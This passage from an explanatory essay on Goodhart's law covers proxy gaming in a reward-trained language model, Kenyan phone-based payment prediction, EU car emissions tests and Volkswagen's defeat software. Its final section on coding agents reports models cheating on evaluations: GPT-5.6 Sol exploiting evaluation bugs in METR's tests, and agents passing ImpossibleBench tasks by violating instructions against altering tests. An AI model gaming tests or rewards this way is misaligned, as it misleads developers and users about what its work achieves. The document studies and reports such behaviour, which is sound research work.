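Most of this fall came from missing answers. Before training, 90% of responses gave a clear yes or no in the required form, and afterwards 11% did. Sahoo and Shenk had told the model to put its answer at the end and limited it to 256 tokens. The reward for length rose up to about 308 words, more than would fit, so the model filled the space and its conclusion may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot tell this apart from a learned habit of not committing to an answer, and that a test with a higher limit would settle it. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, but on only about 35 questions.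 On a smaller set it was right once in five.

They also tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which stayed close to zero throughout training. On the 320 questions, it works out to about 0.10 before training and 0.03 after. This small change understates the collapse in accuracy, because a model that guesses scores about the same as one that does not answer.

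The experiment is a weaker test of causal Goodhart than it first appears. Before training, answers that sounded more like a lawyer's were slightly less likely to be correct, so training had no useful correlation to destroy. The result is also partly extremal, because the harm came from pushing length against the token limit. The experiment covered only one model and one training run. Still, it shows that a trained model can raise an exactly counted feature in a way unrelated to the goal. It is also evidence that such features don't behave like regressional error, because in that case correctness should have risen, only more slowly than the reward.

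Measuring more features of the same kind did not help. A score that Sahoo and Shenk designed to detect this sort of failure depended almost entirely on length, so it rose along with the reward. They also checked whether the cited cases had plausible names. All 12 case names that their program found in a sample of the trained model's answers passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times. They recommend looking up each citation in a database of real cases instead.

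Garrabrant's view that such errors are easy to avoid is partly right here. Asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length would probably have prevented most of the damage, but someone had to notice the problem before proposing either change. Sahoo and Shenk propose a more general remedy, which is to add correctness to the reward. They estimate that its weight would have to exceed about 2, because a bare "Yes" scores about −1.1 on the surface features while the trained model's long answers score about 1.0. This remedy requires questions with known answers, which rules out most open-ended requests.

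## Payments based on phone use: people who change what is measured

Unlike the patients in the heart trials, who had no reason to influence their cholesterol readings, borrowers have a reason to influence their credit scores. In Kenya, many lenders use machine learning to predict from an applicant's phone use whether that person will repay a small loan. Applicants who learn which habits raise their limit can change those habits without becoming more likely to repay. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a single day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether a predictor can withstand this kind of adversarial divergence.

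### The app and its weekly challenges

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to what an algorithm inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones through the Busara Center, a behavioural research organization in Nairobi. An app on each phone recorded more than 1,000 indicators, such as the number of texts sent and the battery level, and offered a new "challenge" every week. G was the payment a participant should have received given a fixed characteristic, such as income. M was the payment the algorithm calculated from that week's phone use.

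In control weeks, the payment did not depend on phone use. In other weeks, the app paid a randomly chosen rate for a single habit, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last phase, from November 2019 to January 2020, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person.

During that last phase, the researchers randomly varied the predictor and how much people knew about it. The ordinary predictor was LASSO, a regression that shrinks its coefficients and drops weak features. They fitted it to phone use in control weeks. They fitted the manipulation-resistant predictor to the phone use they expected after people had responded to the rule. Each rule used at most three features so that it would fit on a small screen. Some participants learned only which characteristic the app was predicting. Others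 saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls and texts.

### What it costs to fake a habit

Björkegren and colleagues used the weeks that paid for one habit at a time to estimate how easily people could change each habit. They used the same cost formula as Hennessy and Goodhart, so a person who earns β cents per unit changes the habit by β/c, where c measures how hard the habit is to change. Since the app had assigned the rates at random, the researchers could estimate c by comparing each person's paid weeks with their control weeks.

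| Habit | Estimated c (cents per unit squared) | Extra units a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Lengthening the average call by one second | 3.1 million | almost none |

Some people could also change their habits more easily than others. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. When the researchers included differences they could not explain, a person at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as a person at the 10th.

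Accounting for these costs changed the rule for predicting income. The ordinary predictor added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. According to the formula, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week under this rule. The manipulation-resistant predictor still added 0.54 cents for each call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It replaced texts received with evening texts, which cost a little more to fake.

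### Accuracy before and after the rule paid

The table shows the typical gap between the payment people received and the payment they should have received (the root mean squared error), pooled over eight characteristics.

| Condition | Ordinary predictor | Manipulation-resistant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Payment depends on the rule, rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
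| Payment depends on the rule, rule public | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The ordinary prediction rule was about 2% more accurate than the manipulation-resistant one when nothing depended on the predictions. When the rules determined payments and everyone could read them, the ordinary rule's error was 12% larger (p = 0.021). Publishing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Switching to the manipulation-resistant rule and publishing that one raised the error by only 9.3%, an increase about 59% smaller.

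The advantage is real but may be smaller in other settings. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the latest online appendix to the paper, explains that the researchers preferred characteristics for which the two predictors differed noticeably, so the eight may be easier to game than a random selection. Half of them also describe phone activity itself, such as the number of texts a person sent in the first week. For income alone, the published rules had errors of $3.68 and $3.48, a difference that could easily be chance because each figure comes from fewer than a hundred weekly observations. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even in control weeks the predictor was only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount would have been.

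The behavioural model also overestimated the error of the published ordinary rule, forecasting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its forecast for the manipulation-resistant rule ($4.02) was close. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding habits that are easy to fake, and that exact costs may not be essential. They also asked 171 people, most of them online workers in the United States, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. In simulations, a rule trained on these guesses was still considerably more accurate than the ordinary rule at predicting income, and about as accurate at predicting intelligence.

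### A worked example with two features

In the experiment the two predictors differed by a few per cent before payment, but the gap can be much larger. Suppose G has mean 0 and variance 1, and two features each equal G plus independent noise. The noise variance is 0.25 for feature A and 0.5 for feature B, so A predicts G better. Half of the people cannot fake either feature. Each of the others raises A by 4 times the weight the rule gives it, and B by 0.2 times its weight.

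The error below is the average squared difference between the rule's score and G, after subtracting the average effect of faking. Giving everyone the same score would produce an error of 1.

| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error before it pays | Error once it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate on undisturbed data | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Uses only B | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
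| Most accurate after people respond | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The rule that was most accurate before people responded becomes the least accurate afterward. When A has a weight of 0.57, each person who can fake it raises it by about 2.3, which adds about 1.3 to their score. Removing A is better, but it throws away information. The most accurate rule after people respond gives A about half its former weight. Real data contain the same conflict between how well a habit predicts and how hard it is to change. In Nairobi, average battery level was among the habits that best predicted income or intelligence, but anyone can raise it by charging the phone more often.

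Suppose the measurement of A improves until its noise variance is 0.01. The most accurate rule on undisturbed data then puts nearly all its weight on A (0.97), and its error falls from 0.14 to 0.01. Once the rule determines payments, its error rises to 3.56, about six times what it was with the cruder measurement. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis, less noise leads to a larger weight and so to more faking. If the rule's designer anticipates the faking, the improvement helps slightly. The best rule then gives A a weight of 0.30, and its error is 0.20 instead of 0.22.

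Standard safeguards against noise don't solve this problem. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, increasing the LASSO penalty removed the hard-to-fake feature first, because it was the weaker predictor. Restricting the rule to hard-to-fake features worked better against gaming but sometimes left no feature predictive enough to use.

### Stakes and unequal ability to game

Hennessy and Goodhart's remedy of subtracting the expected overshoot works because everyone overshoots by the same amount. Subtracting the average is not enough in the example above, because half of the people faked nothing and the other half gained twice the average. The rule does not distinguish people with a high G from people who are good at faking.

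The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik modelled this problem in *Muddled Information* (2019). *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the phone study, summarizes their result that behaviour reveals less about people when some can manipulate it more easily than others and nobody can observe these differences. In Frankel and Kartik's model, raising the stakes can make the measure less informative, because people who are good at gaming it then do so more.

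Suppose a rule in the example uses only feature A, with a weight of 0.8, which is the best weight on undisturbed data. Before the rule pays anything, G accounts for 80% of the variance in A. When it pays, people who can fake raise A by 3.2, and G's share falls to 26%. If the payment doubles, they raise A by 6.4, and the share falls to 9%. If everyone were equally good at faking, A would rise by the same amount for everyone, and G's share would stay at 80% whatever the payment.

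The phone data support this explanation. When Björkegren and colleagues removed unexplained differences in people's ability to game the rules from their behavioural model, it ranked published rules by error no better than a model that assumed nobody changed their habits. Much of the benefit of their correction therefore came from allowing for some people gaming more than others, rather than from predicting the average change in behaviour.

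Frankel and Kartik's later paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, recommends that a decision-maker commit in advance to giving such data less weight than it would deserve once people have responded to the rule. For the rule that uses only A, the best committed weight is about 0.40, with an error of 0.50. After people have responded to that rule, a regression on the new data would give a weight of 0.53, which would predict G more accurately if people's behavior stayed the same. But people would respond to the higher weight by faking more. The decision-maker therefore has to keep the lower weight even when raising it appears to improve accuracy, and someone who cannot credibly promise to do so loses part of the benefit.

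A company that regularly retrains its rule, as is common in industry, cannot keep such a promise. Each retraining fits a new rule to people's behavior under the previous one, without accounting for how they will respond to the new rule. In the example, the weight starts at 0.80, moves to 0.26, 0.66 and 0.34, and eventually settles at about 0.47, with an error of 0.53, slightly worse than the committed rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with three features, in which retraining never settled. Every new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The first had a squared error of 0.25 on its own data and about 4,200 once people had responded. The corresponding errors for the manipulation-resistant rule were 7.3 and 6.9.

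Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. Someone publishes a rule, people change what it measures about them at a cost, and the rule's author tries to choose the rule that will be most accurate after those changes. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in 2016 that finding a rule close to the best one is computationally intractable in general, but they gave an efficient method for some kinds of cost. This theory assumes that the rule's author knows the costs. Björkegren and colleagues believe that theirs was the first study to estimate the costs, apply the resulting rule and measure its accuracy while people were trying to game it.

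### When the response is real improvement

In the phone experiment, making more calls did not make anyone richer. An exam is different if students respond by studying, because studying improves the knowledge the exam is meant to measure. Björkegren and colleagues mention this case but exclude it from their model, which treats every response as manipulation that leaves the person's true characteristic unchanged.

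Suppose that A is an exam mark and that the people who can raise it do so by learning, so G rises by as much as A. With a weight of 0.8, the variance in A rises from 1.25 to 3.81, as it did with faking, but G now accounts for 93% of that variance instead of 26%, because the incentive created differences in knowledge. Measuring A more precisely made the faked feature worse, but it makes the exam a better measure and a stronger incentive. When the noise variance of A falls to 0.01, the best weight on undisturbed data rises from 0.80 to 0.99, and the average student learns 1.98 units instead of 1.60.

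People can raise their score on most measures either by improving the quality being measured or by raising the score without improving it. A student can study or memorize past answers, and the exam's accuracy depends on which takes less effort per mark. More precise measurement does not change that comparison. The examiner has to make memorizing less rewarding, for example by setting new questions each year, or make learning easier.

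Faking can also be informative if people with a high G find it easier, because it then separates them further from the rest. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case and found that manipulation improved even the ordinary predictor, while their own method increased the weight on the manipulated feature. In the experiment, people with advanced technical skills were better at changing their phone habits, so a rule meant to find such people could in principle use that ability. But the same ability would be a nuisance in a rule meant to identify people with low incomes.

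### Keeping the measure secret

A study in Nairobi partly tested Garrabrant's suggestion of keeping the proxy secret, which he thought might work with ordinary people. Participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners, for example, had to guess which habits it rewarded, and they often guessed wrong. Across all the challenges, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour under a secret rule went in the direction the rule penalized. When people could read the rule, 75% went in the direction it rewarded. With a secret rule, the ordinary predictor's error was $3.78, only 3% above its level in control weeks.

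The conditions of this test favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted one week, and the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge for a characteristic whose published formula they had already seen, which ruled out an obvious way for a secret to leak. Real borrowers apply repeatedly and talk to one another, and the fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out a lender's rule by experiment. Björkegren and colleagues note that when people discover a secret rule, the damage can come unexpectedly. Officials can exploit rules too. According to a study cited in the 2020 paper, after local officials in Colombia learned how a welfare programme decided who was eligible, manipulation reached an amount equal to about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

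Keeping the payment formula secret reduces faking mainly because applicants misjudge how much it pays for changes in phone use. Applicants who care only about their expected payment, and whose guesses are right on average, fake as much on average as they would if they knew the formula. Uncertainty alone discourages only applicants who dislike risk. As applicants gain experience and guess better, secrecy reduces faking less, even if nobody publishes the formula.

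European Union data protection law limits how much a lender can hide, because it requires organizations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Secrecy also removes the benefit of measures that people can improve honestly. For example, an examiner who hides the syllabus to stop cramming weakens the incentive to learn, because students cannot direct their study towards what the exam covers.

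## Car emissions tests before and after they were tightened

Regulators have to publish their car emissions tests because manufacturers must know what their cars have to pass, whereas a lender can try to hide its formula from borrowers. So when European cars began to emit much less in the laboratory than on the road, regulators changed the test. Researchers have records of road emissions from before and after the change.

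The official tests cover two kinds of emission that need separate treatment. Carbon dioxide (CO2) warms the climate, and a car emits it in proportion to the fuel it burns. Nitrogen oxides (NOx) damage people's lungs, and the amount a car emits depends mainly on how well it cleans its exhaust. For both, G is low emissions on the road, M is the official test value, and the gap is the percentage by which road emissions exceed that value.

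The European Union adopted CO2 limits for new cars in 2009. The limits apply to the average of each manufacturer's laboratory values, so a reduction that appears only in the laboratory counts as much as one that also occurs on the road. Manufacturers also have far more at stake than a borrower who sends fewer texts.

### Carbon dioxide under the old test

Until 2017, official values came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a 20-minute laboratory programme of gentle acceleration, steady speeds and long stops. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has for years compared these values with the fuel use that German drivers log on the website Spritmonitor.de. *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest edition of the series, puts the gap at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and at a peak of about 37% for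 those registered in 2016. An earlier ICCT update put it at 42%, according to Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, so the level is uncertain by several percentage points.

The driving programme stayed the same throughout, so its artificiality alone cannot explain why the gap grew ninefold. Both the cars and the way manufacturers tested them changed. Many cars gained start-stop systems, for example, which switch the engine off at a standstill and save more fuel in a test with long stops than in most real driving. Tolerances in the rules also let manufacturers start the test with a fully charged battery and declare a value up to 4% below the one they had measured.

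Random error cannot explain the gap either, because it nearly cancels out in an average over millions of cars.

The CO2 limits achieved much less than they appeared to. Between 2009 and 2020, the average official CO2 value of new cars fell by 26%, but their estimated road emissions fell by only 12%.

### The change of test

From September 2017, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) gradually replaced the old test. The WLTP lasts about 30 minutes, has higher speeds and fewer stops, accounts for optional equipment and leaves less room for favourable test settings.

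Researchers could compare the road emissions of cars registered in 2018 with both the old and new official values. According to Díaz and colleagues, these emissions were 30% above the old values but only about 8% above the new ones. An ICCT study of the new test's first year found that the new values were about 21% higher than the old ones, which explains the difference. For example, a car with an old value of 100 grams per kilometre that emits 130 on the road would have a new value of 121, and 130 is about 7% more than 121.

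The whole improvement therefore came from a higher M. Car buyers got a more realistic estimate of their fuel costs, but no car became cleaner. The new driving programme and the tighter tolerances took effect together, so these figures do not show how much each contributed.

### How far the gap reopened

Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records their fuel use and distance travelled. The European Environment Agency publishes the readings, and its latest dataset covers 9.9 million cars and vans first registered between 2021 and 2024. Díaz and colleagues analysed an earlier release with 7.8 million cars. The table compares their results with the drivers' own records, leaving out plug-in hybrids.

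| Year of registration | Official test | Gap in drivers' records | Gap in on-board meters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | 4% | |
| 2016 | Old | 37% | |
| 2018 | Old | 30% | |
| 2018 | New | 8% | |
| 2021 | New | about 11% | 17.7% |
| 2022 | New | 11–12% | 18.3% |
| 2023 | New | 12% | 19.2% |
| 2024 | New | about the same as 2023 | |

By 2023 the gap in the drivers' records had grown back by about 4 of the 22 points that the change of test removed. It grew by less than one point a year, compared with more than two under the old test.

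The meters show a larger gap, probably because they include more company cars. Earlier research found that the gap was about 8 points larger for company cars than for private ones. Company cars typically make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, while the website's users mostly log private cars. If the website covered no company cars, its gap would be about 5 points too small, which is close to the observed difference of 5 to 7 points. In both sources, the gap grew by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023.

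Manufacturers may have learned to do well on the new test, but there are several other possible explanations for the increase.

Part of it may come from how researchers collect and process the data. Garages read most meters during repairs and maintenance, so the newest cars are the last to appear. The data cover about 42% of the cars registered in 2021 but only 13% of those registered in 2023. Díaz and colleagues weighted the sample to match actual registrations, and without these weights the 2023 gap would have been about 23%. The first official figures for 2021 cars were also high. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* reported a gap of 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesel cars, but a similar calculation on the fuller data gives 18.5% for both together. The 2023 gap may also shrink as more readings arrive.

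Estimates from the drivers' records have changed too. In 2024 the ICCT reported that the gap had widened from 8% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). In the 2026 edition, the 2022 gap is 11% to 12%, which cuts the increase by about half. Díaz and colleagues had changed how they convert fuel into CO2 and how they exclude implausible records, which may explain the revision.

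Driving conditions may also have changed. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, estimates that CO2 emissions from petrol and diesel cars fell by about 3% when the Netherlands lowered its daytime motorway speed limit from 130 to 100 km/h. An increase of the same size would explain most of the reopening. The pandemic could have caused such an increase, but a German household survey found no significant effect on average fuel consumption.

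Differences between cars may also matter. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study from the European Commission's research centre, found that weight and engine power were the main factors behind differences in road emissions among petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars. The new test takes weight into account, but drivers on the road can use extra power that a fixed laboratory programme doesn't require.

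The gap may also have looked too small at first because manufacturers inflated their results on the new test. Before the EU had settled its targets for 2025, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) claimed in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that manufacturers planned to test each car twice. They would aim for a low result on the old test, which counted towards the targets then in force, and a high result on the new one, which would set the baseline for later targets. Suppose a car emits 162 g/km on the road and would honestly score 145 on the new test, but its manufacturer arranges a result of 150. The gap is 8% with the inflated result and 12% once the manufacturer stops inflating it. Inflation of 5 g/km would therefore reproduce the whole reopening of the gap without any later gaming, and T&E feared inflation of 10 g/km.

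The gap should rise once and then stay level if manufacturers inflated the baseline, but keep rising if they are gradually learning to exploit the test. The gap in the drivers' records leveled off in 2024, though that is only one year of data from about 3,500 cars.

Díaz and colleagues also report that, excluding cars with no exhaust emissions, the average official value fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated road emissions fell by 1%. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the road estimates for petrol and diesel cars switch from drivers' records to the meters in 2021, and the meters show a gap between official and road emissions that is 5 to 7 points larger. Putting the 2018 figure on the meters' scale would raise it by roughly 5%, so road emissions would have fallen by about 6%, still well short of 16%. Much of the remaining difference comes from plug-in hybrids.

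### Plug-in hybrids and the assumed share of electric driving

A plug-in hybrid has an engine and a battery that its owner can charge from the mains. Its official value is a weighted average,

M = U × B + (1 − U) × E,

where B is what the car emits in the laboratory while it is using up its battery charge and E is what it emits once the battery is empty. U, the utility factor, is the share of distance that regulators assume the car covers in the first state. They take U from a curve that rises with the car's electric range. M therefore depends on a guess about how often people charge their cars, which no laboratory test can check.

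Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids* describes an ICCT analysis of about 920,000 cars. Regulators had assumed an electric share of about 80%, but the meters recorded about 20%. Cars registered in 2023 had an average official value of 29 g/km but emitted about 134 g/km on the road.

By a rough calculation, most of this gap comes from the wrong value of U. If B is zero, an official value of 29 with a U of 0.8 implies that E is 145. If drivers cover only 20% of their distance on the battery, average emissions are 0.8 × 145 = 116 instead of 29. Adding the 19% by which ordinary cars exceed their official values gives 138, close to the 134 on the meters.

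The gap for plug-in hybrids is also growing much faster than for other cars. Díaz and colleagues put it at 265% for cars registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. They averaged each car's own gap, which gives somewhat larger figures than comparing the two fleet averages. Plug-in hybrids are roughly a tenth of new cars with an engine, but including them raises the average gap for all of these cars from 18% to 47%.

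The formula for M explains much of this growth. Suppose B is zero and manufacturers fit larger batteries, which raise U from 0.80 to 0.85. The official value falls by a quarter. If people charge their cars no more often than before, road emissions stay the same, and their ratio to the official value rises from 4 to 5.3. Volvo's cars in the meter data show a similar pattern. Their average official value fell from 52 g/km for 2021 cars to 30 for 2023 cars, while their gap rose from 196% to 409%. These averages imply road emissions of roughly 150 g/km in both years. Across all makes, the share of distance driven mainly on electricity fell as electric range increased, according to Techno-Science.

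T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* analyses European Environment Agency data on cars registered in 2024, which continue the trend. Plug-in hybrids averaged 24 g/km officially and 145 g/km on the road, compared with 169 g/km on the road for conventional combustion cars. The plug-in hybrid sample contained 220,000 cars and, like those for earlier years, may change as more readings arrive.

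Regulators can correct U, the assumed electric share, without changing the laboratory test. They adopted a lower curve that has applied since 2025 and planned a further correction for 2027. In March 2026 car manufacturers and their suppliers asked the Commission to drop the tightening, in a letter titled *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*. The Commission has since proposed delaying the next correction until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. These cars have the highest U, because U rises with range. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. From 2030 the Commission would update U regularly from road data.

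### Nitrogen oxides and the Volkswagen case

Volkswagen designed its diesel cars to behave differently during the official test. In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. Both Volkswagens met the US limit for NOx in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road.

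In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the exhaust treatment fully during the test and reduced it on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

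The laboratory had measured the Volkswagens' exhaust correctly, so a more accurate analyser would have given the same reassuring result. Even a longer or more varied test programme might have failed if the cars' software could still recognize it. Testers of coding agents face a similar difficulty.

Other manufacturers sold cars that reduced their exhaust treatment without detecting whether they were being tested. European investigations after 2015 found many cars that treated their exhaust less outside a range of mild temperatures that included those of the test laboratory. The manufacturers said that this protected the engine. In 2022 the European Court of Justice ruled that they could not justify the reduction on those grounds if it would operate for most of the year. Before that ruling, the boundary between using a tolerance and deceiving the regulator was partly a legal question.

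Since September 2017, the EU has required new car models to meet a NOx limit on the road as well as in the laboratory, with a portable analyser on board measuring emissions in town, country and motorway traffic. The rule has covered all new cars since September 2019. In 2014 the ICCT found that modern diesel cars emitted on average about 560 mg/km on the road, seven times the European laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. The road test at first allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit (168 mg/km) and later 1.43 times (114 mg/km). Even under the looser rule, a typical car from the 2014 study would have had to cut its emissions by about 70% to pass. Road measurements have generally found much lower NOx emissions from diesel cars approved under these rules than from the diesel cars that came just before them.

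The allowance of 1.43 exists because a portable analyser is less accurate than a laboratory one. Regulators accepted more random error in exchange for a test under realistic conditions, and the cars became cleaner. The road test still excludes extreme cold and very aggressive driving, when a car may emit far more.

### Causes of the gaps and the use of road data

The table sorts the causes of the two gaps.

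| Cause | Carbon dioxide | Nitrogen oxides | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions unlike the road | Gentle driving programme, assumed electric share | Mild laboratory temperatures | Wider coverage in the new laboratory test, road tests for NOx |
| Legal use of tolerances | Full battery at the start, declared values below measured ones | Reduced treatment in the cold, until courts ruled against it | Tighter rules |
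| Deception | T&E's claim about inflated baselines | Volkswagen's software | Measurement on the road |

The CO2 gap fell from 30% to 8% because the test had wider coverage and tighter tolerances. Measuring the goal itself, emissions on the road, has so far reduced only the NOx gap. More precise instruments did not contribute to either reduction.

The EU has measured cars' CO2 emissions on the road since 2021, but the gap between road and laboratory values has not shrunk, because regulators still use laboratory values to judge whether manufacturers meet their targets. By contrast, a car that fails the road test for NOx cannot go on sale. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, the Commission has to publish a method by 31 December 2026 for using road data to adjust manufacturers' CO2 averages, starting in 2030. Díaz and colleagues argue that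 the adjustments could start in 2027.

One proposal would lower a manufacturer's target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its cars' road emissions and their laboratory values. If a manufacturer cut its laboratory values by 1.7% without changing its cars' road emissions, its gap would grow from 18% to 20%, but its target would also fall by 1.7%, so it would gain nothing. The original 18% gap would remain, because the proposal corrects only for growth.

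The correction would also give manufacturers a reason to want low meter readings, and they supply most of the readings themselves. They must prove the meters' accuracy before a model goes on sale. Since 2023, member states have also collected readings at routine inspections. The European Commission notes that national authorities must test cars already in use to check their official CO2 values. Meter data can also be checked against fuel purchases, and TNO reports that Dutch fuel-card records agree with it.

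## Coding agents and the tests that grade them

Volkswagen's software could only recognize the official emissions test. A coding agent may have more opportunities to game its tests, because it often works on the same computer as the tests that grade it. Coding agents are language models that read and edit files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. Developers train and rank them with automatic tests, short programs that run the agent's code and report a pass or a fail. G is software that does what the user asked for, and M is the share of tasks on which the code passes.

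The same code nearly always gets the same result, so M has very little random error. Any large error comes from a mismatch between what the tests check and what the request asked for.

### How accurate the tests are

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these tasks, three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

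Many flawed tasks got through this review. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other problems.

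The flawed tasks come to about 82 of the 500, or 16.4%. A model that solved every other task but could not guess the unstated requirements would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further gains would increasingly have come from knowing those requirements. Although the tests were hidden, OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes, presumably because the projects are public and the models had seen them in training.

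OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

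Broken tests can lower a score by rejecting correct fixes that lack an unstated detail, or raise it by checking too little and passing incomplete fixes. The engineers named insufficient checking as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark.

The best model's pass rate of 80.3% corresponds to 587 tasks. The engineers did not call 482 of the tasks broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the 249 they did call broken. Tests that check too little can account for about 69 of those. The model passed the other 36 or more despite tests or instructions that the engineers considered unfair. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or the engineers may have been too strict.

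### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

Exploitation can distort a score far more than these flaws do. The evaluation organization METR (2026) found this in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

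METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
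|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The choice of rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the upper end of the interval under the usual rule is 8 times the lower end. More runs on the same tasks would narrow the intervals but would not help METR choose a rule. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

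METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol is not far beyond other leading models, which fits the lowest figure best. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours is roughly the same as the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below the one for its Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

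### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

In ordinary benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether an agent passed by solving the task or by exploiting the tests. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the task description. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

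Eight models attempted 349 altered tasks of each type from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each type from LiveCodeBench, a set of smaller programming problems. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. The difference between 76% and 54% has at least two possible explanations. Conflicting tests are harder to satisfy by any method, and they are obviously wrong, whereas an agent might mistake a single changed result for the real requirement.

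Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions, using the tasks with conflicting tests.

| Change | Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of looser ones, small problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Same change, small problems | o3 | above 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of looser ones, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Same change, SWE-bench tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
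| Option to stop and flag the task for a person, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Same option, SWE-bench tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several, SWE-bench tasks | average of all models | 38% | 33% |

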